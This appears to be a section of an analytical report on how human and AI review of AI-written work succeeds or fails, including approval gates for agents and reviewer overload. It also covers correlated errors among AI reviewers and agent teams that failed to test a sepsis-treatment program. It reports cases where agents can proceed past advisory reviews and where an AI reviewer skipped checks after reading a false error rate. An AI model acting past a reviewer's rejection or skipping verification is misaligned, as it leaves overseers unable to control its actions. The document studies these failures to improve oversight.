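One organisation can have a summation structure within each output and a weakest-link structure across outputs. Suppose a software release consists of three AI-written components, each with one error, and two reviewers read each component independently. Either reviewer can catch the error, so their efforts add up, but a missed error in any component ruins the release. Each reviewer gains 10 from a clean release and loses 1 for each unit of effort.

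In the best equilibrium, the two reviewers of each component put in 2.02 units between them, and the release is clean 65% of the time. Both figures are the same as in the earlier example of divided work, which had one reviewer per part. The three extra reviewers make no difference because each pair stops at the total that one reviewer would have chosen. A reviewer would read less if reassured about her partner, but more if reassured about the other pairs.

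*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an audit that combines best-shot and weakest-link technologies, though it doesn't use these terms. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to test whether they understand work that AI systems may largely have done. Only one person needs to be able to explain each important aspect (best-shot), but a single critical gap fails the audit (weakest-link). A team of five could therefore fail even if each member understands most of the work, because all five may understand the same parts.

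### One approval, or one report from a user

Some agents must ask permission before doing something risky, such as deleting files. Suppose any of three people can give it, and each would refuse 90% of bad requests. If the system sends each request to one of them at random and that person's refusal is final, they stop 90% of bad requests. If a refused request can go to the next person, they stop 73%.

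Suppose that one of the three approves everything without reading. When the system picks an approver at random and refusals are final, they still stop 60% of bad requests. But if everyone receives the request and the first answer counts, they may stop none, because the person who doesn't read may always answer first. An organisation that lets any of several people approve an agent's actions should therefore assign each request to one of them and make refusals binding on the rest. There seem to be no published data on how such rules affect approvers' care.

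A reviewer's rejection must also be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection but leaves the agent able to proceed, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. If the agent can proceed anyway, more careful review does not stop the action under any of the three technologies.

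After release, one user who notices a fault can help everyone by reporting it. If each user who meets the fault has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 users will do so. But on average, 99 users will meet the fault before anyone reports it. User reports are therefore a poor safeguard against faults that do serious harm the first time they occur.

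Users who notice a fault may also leave the reporting to someone else. Suppose a correction is worth ten minutes of each user's time and a report takes one minute to write. If two users notice the fault and each reports it with the same probability, the chance that neither does is 1% in equilibrium, as with the two jurors who could each buy information. If a hundred users notice it, the chance that nobody reports it is nearly 10%.

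Someone then has to read the reports. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) describes how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne on 1 February 2026, after low-quality AI reports had made sorting through submissions unsustainable. If developers can read only a tenth of the reports, picked at random, they have only a 10% chance of seeing a fault that only one user reports, however observant the users are.

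### Volume and review capacity

AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI already writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

Much AI-assisted work has no second reader. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined code changes that people and AI systems had made together in open-source projects, and found that 79% of the accepted changes had received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

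*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how growing volume affects review. The study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, AI systems were writing about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

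The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. But since there were so many more changes, these shares imply that the number with a written comment rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, and approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. As far as comments measure care, people did as much careful reviewing as before but had much more work to cover.

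Findings from other projects depend on whether comments are counted per change or per line of code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than changes by people. Bodkin and colleagues find that in leading open-source AI projects, human comments per line of code have fallen as output has grown. Both can be true if AI-written changes are longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change was 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

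Suppose a reviewer has time for 2.30 units of effort on each output, which catches 90% of errors, and the number of outputs then doubles. She catches 68% of errors if she spreads her time evenly, but only 45% if she reads half the outputs as carefully as before and approves the rest unread.

The organisation may not notice the second of these outcomes. If the original outputs contained 100 errors, she caught 90 and missed 10. With twice as many outputs, she still catches 90 but misses 110. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors increase with volume. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but engineers reverse a change only after somebody finds a problem with it.

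Naito argues that human review becomes nominal when the number of outputs, multiplied by the time each needs, persistently exceeds the time reviewers have. If the load grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito hasn't calibrated this theoretical model to any institution. It is also meant for places such as patent offices and journals, which can't easily control how much work people send them, whereas a company can limit how many changes its own agents submit.

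The same concern arises for agents that act rather than write. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, lists among the possible failures of these systems oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

### Overload or free-riding

An overloaded reviewer would read more of each output if she had the time. A free-riding reviewer has the time but chooses not to use it. In both cases, an outside observer sees quick approvals and missed errors. The two differ in how reviewers respond to changes:

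| Change | If reviewers only free-ride | If reviewers are only overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague stops checking an output that others also check | The others read it more carefully | The others have no time to read more |
| Fewer outputs arrive | Reading time per output stays the same | Reading time per output rises |
| The penalty for every missed error goes up | Reading time rises | Reading time stays the same |

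The last row assumes that an overloaded reviewer already uses all her working time. The same penalty for every output gives her no reason to move time from one output to another. It may lead her to reject outputs she hasn't read, which protects the organisation but delays good work. A penalty or a named reviewer can therefore correct free-riding, while overload calls for fewer or shorter outputs, more staff, or a decision about which outputs most need reading.

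Requiring a second reader is a poor remedy for overload if the organisation doesn't hire more readers. Each reader can then spend only half as long on an output as a single reader did. As in the earlier example of two reviewers who share the work equally, detection stays at 90% if they miss errors independently and falls to 68% if their catches are nested.

The evidence so far fits overload somewhat better than free-riding. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who mostly described how they checked their own agents' work, so reliance on a fellow reviewer can't easily explain their shortcuts. One said that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Some also had to reread the code after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others.

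The number of commented reviews stayed steady at the company He and colleagues studied, as it would if reviewers had no more time to give. But automated review spread from about 19% to 84% of changes over the same period, and people may have read less because they relied on it. To separate the two explanations, a company could randomly vary both the number of outputs per reviewer and the use of automated review, then count how many planted errors people catch.

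Shorter reading times can also be justified. In Lijo's example, a reviewer should spend 12.3 minutes on a draft if 10% of drafts contain an error. If better AI systems reduce this to 1%, she should spend about 50 seconds. She would then catch only 15% of the remaining errors, but catching more would not be worth the extra reading time. This conclusion depends on how much harm a missed error does, so it doesn't justify quick approval where one error could do far more damage than in this example.

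The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could help with both problems. If people know that an auditor may ask them to explain AI-written work, they have a personal reason to understand it, which counteracts free-riding. A failed audit also pauses any release that depends on the work, which could keep output from growing faster than people can follow it. Auditors can check a random sample instead of everything. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90. However, questioning five people about one project takes time from all five, so in an overloaded organisation audits leave less time for review.

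## When an AI system is one of the reviewers

An organisation that is short of human reviewers can have an AI system read the work as well. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually did this for 84% of its code changes. An extra AI reading costs little, so an organisation can order several. How many more errors the organisation catches depends on how much less its people read, and on whether the AI reviewer misses the same errors as other models or the system that wrote the output.

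### How much a person still reads

Suppose again that a reviewer gains 10 from each catch and loses 1 for each unit of effort. On her own, she puts in 2.30 units of effort and catches 90% of errors. Now an AI reviewer checks the same output, and she knows what share of errors it catches but not which ones.

If one flag stops the work and the two reviewers miss errors independently, her reading matters only for errors the AI reviewer misses. When it catches 70% of errors, each minute of her reading is worth 30% of what it was, so she stops at 1.10 units. Together they catch 90% of errors, the same as she did alone, so she reads about half as much and detection doesn't improve. If the 10 covers all the harm that a missed error does, she isn't free-riding, and neither is a second reviewer who reads briefly after a careful first one.

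Under best-shot, the human reviewer has to repeat the AI reviewer's work before she finds anything new. She gains 7.0 by leaving the review to an AI reviewer that catches 70% of errors, but only 6.7 by reading for 2.30 units. So she stops reading, and detection falls from 90% to 70%. In this example, any AI reviewer that catches between 67% and 90% of errors makes detection worse.

The effect reverses if the AI reviewer covers a separate part. Suppose it checks the references while the human reviewer checks the argument, each part contains an error, and the output is worth 10 to her only if both errors are caught. Their efforts are complements, so she reads more when the AI reviewer is better.

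| Errors the AI reviewer catches | Summation: her effort, errors caught | Best-shot: her effort, errors caught | Separate parts: her effort, clean outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61, 90% | 2.30, 90% | 1.61, 40% |
| 70% | 1.10, 90% | 0, 70% | 1.95, 60% |
| 90% | 0, 90% | 0, 90% | 2.20, 80% |
| 99% | 0, 99% | 0, 99% | 2.29, 89% |

### AI reviewers of the same paper

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' human reviewers, with up to three reviewers per paper. The rest came from three AI agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each agent read the pre-review manuscript, along with any supplementary files and code, and wrote up to five criticisms per paper.

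To measure overlap, the researchers compared each criticism with other reviewers' criticisms of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A language model that had agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample judged the 65,704 pairs. The match rate was 3.4% for criticisms by two people, 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% for two AI reviewers.

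This sixfold gap overstates the difference, because human reviews averaged about nine criticisms and AI reviews about four. On these averages, each human criticism had about 0.3 matches in another person's review, and each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review, which is a threefold gap. The limit of five criticisms may also have increased the overlap, if it led all three agents to pick the most obvious problems.

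One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same share as another human did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had missed criticisms independently, three would have raised 61% and two would have raised 47%, so the three did about as well as two independent reviewers would have. Part of this shortfall may arise because some problems are harder to spot than others, rather than because the models share weaknesses.

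The first AI reviewer on a human panel adds about as much variety as another person would, and further AI reviewers add less. AI reviewers also raise false alarms. Scientists judged 82% to 86% of their criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Three AI reviews of one paper contain about 13 criticisms, of which about two are wrong, and someone has to spend time identifying them.

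AI reviewers are most useful for checking what people don't check. In 28 comments, the scientists praised them for inspecting a paper's code, and one scientist admitted that they rarely do this themselves because it takes so long. If an AI reviewer reads the code while people read the paper, they are nearly reviewing separate parts.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found similar agreement among AI reviewers of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They generated new AI reviews of 60 submissions and compared them with the human reviews. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The texts of the AI reviews were also more alike than those of the human reviews. Shared wording could explain some of that, but the difference grew when the researchers compared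 only the weaknesses and questions each review raised.

### Correlated errors across models

Agreement between AI reviewers would do no harm if they agreed only when they were right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

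k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. A majority of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Other papers also find correlation between models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to 2.6, though it still did better than any of its members. The correlation in that panel was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

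Correlated errors are most harmful under majority rule. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. Nobody could tell from the votes alone which model was right on a given question. A flagged error is often easier to settle, because a person can look up the disputed figure. An organisation that uses several AI reviewers should therefore investigate a flag from any one of them when it has the resources, instead of waiting for a majority.

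Some errors get past every model. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Suppose that every available model misses the same fifth of errors and that each catches 90% of the rest independently. One AI reviewer then catches 72% of errors, two catch 79%, and adding more can't raise the share above 80%. Capture-recapture estimates rely on the errors that reviewers catch in common, so they can't reveal the missing fifth. A person who knows what kind of error the models miss should look for that kind.

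An AI system is an especially doubtful choice to review its own output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites Tsui's finding that, across 14 models, models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to measuring what a different reviewer adds. The experiment used 30 pieces of code and text, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote them caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller model from another developer did no better than the original. Song worked alone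 and excluded some sessions because of failures or doubtful records, so the result needs replication.

Choosing more accurate models may also make it harder to choose models that make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. If that continues, review by several AI systems will move from summation towards best-shot as the systems improve. However, the overlap varies widely between pairs of models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), when at least one model in a pair got a science question wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time.

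### An AI reviewer that trusts the draft

An AI reviewer's effort can also depend on what it reads about the work. Lijo tested this in October 2026 by having one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short briefs, each giving nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Each brief contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

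When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked all nine figures. Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

In the main test, 30% of drafts contained an error, but in one condition the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. It then checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures on average, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was told the true rate, none got through. The difference came entirely from effort, because the reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. Based on the times given in the instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief, but the missed errors lost an average of 135 minutes.

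A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but did not look anything up.

The reviewer responded sensibly to false information. It wasn't free-riding, because it had no colleague to rely on and its instructions included the full cost of a missed error. The same could happen in a chain of AI reviewers. Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error and a first reviewer catches 90% of them. Among the drafts it passes, 4.1% contain an error, so a second reviewer with the same costs can reasonably check nothing. But if the first reviewer actually catches only half the errors, the rate is 17.6%, and the second should have checked everything.

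Lijo worked alone, tested one reviewer model and studied no people. The model followed costs given in its instructions, so its behavior may be a poor guide to how a model would act if it had to judge the stakes itself. Because Lijo planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would miss the kinds of error that AI drafters make.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents can leave errors uncaught even when a single agent would have looked for them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all built on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program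 could do both.

In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. With the two least capable models, the gap was at most about 5 points.

The researchers suspected that responsibility had become diffuse, so they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix the problem. Averaged over the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and fixing, the gap was 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it.

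That share doesn't prove that less testing caused the harm, since the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgement, though it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

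Testing the complete program is a best-shot task, because one agent that runs it and reports the result can alert the whole team. If nobody is assigned the job, each agent may leave it to the others. But free-riding in the economic sense requires a private cost of testing, and the agents in the experiment had none. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that agents keep to the part they have been given. Users often want this, since an agent that rewrites other people's files without permission can also do damage.

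The effects of the remedies partly fit both explanations. Putting one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, improved results on the sepsis task, and adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program did not close the gap, even though this also gave each agent permission to fix other parts. That favours something like the problem of choosing a single volunteer, but an agent busy with its own part may have followed the narrower instruction instead. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety.

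Researchers could separate the explanations by giving every agent the same whole program to check and varying only the number of agents. If each agent tested less often in a larger team, it would be relying on the others. If each agent tested just as often, dividing the program into parts would be the more likely cause.

### Accepting a review and leaving it to AI

People can also hand over a review that they have agreed to do themselves. Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models academic reviewers who differ in conscientiousness, meaning here how burdensome they find careful reading. Each can decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI-written report. The payoffs, before any attempt to detect AI-written reports, are:

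- decline: 0
- read: R + ψ − c
- submit an AI-written report: R + ψγ

R, which is negative, is the burden of taking on a review. ψ is the reward for a report that looks careful, c is the effort the reviewer spends reading, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how convincing an AI-written report looks. Shirking becomes worthwhile once γ reaches −R/ψ.

Suppose R is −2, ψ is 5, and reviewers' costs of reading are spread evenly between 0 and 6. The threshold is then 0.4.

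| How convincing AI-written reports are (γ) | Invited reviewers who accept | Share of those who read | Chance that none of three reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 17% | 58% |

At the threshold, everyone who used to read still does. The share of reviewers who read falls because people who would have declined to review now accept, and the editor can't tell them apart from those who read. Former readers stop reading only as AI-written reports become even more convincing.

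A reviewer's payoff doesn't depend on what the other reviewers do or on whether the journal publishes a bad paper, so a reviewer who shirks by submitting an AI-written report isn't free-riding on the others. The same person would shirk as the only reviewer, so naming one reviewer wouldn't help. A penalty for AI-written reports could help, but in Hakobyan's main analysis reviewers don't anticipate detection, so detection only removes some of the empty reports after they arrive.

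There is some evidence that reviewers hand over their work to AI. Baumann and colleagues used labels from detection software that classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI, and some of them may have read the paper first. The organisers of ICML 2026 hid marks in the papers to detect AI use. They flagged about 1% of reviews for breaking a ban that the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 submissions in response.

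The harm to the editor may be greater than Hakobyan's model implies. Hakobyan assumes that the random errors in reviewers' reports are unrelated, so they partly cancel when the editor averages several reports. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores. If the errors in three AI-written reports are correlated to the same degree, the average of those reports contains about twice as much random variation as the average of three reports with unrelated errors.
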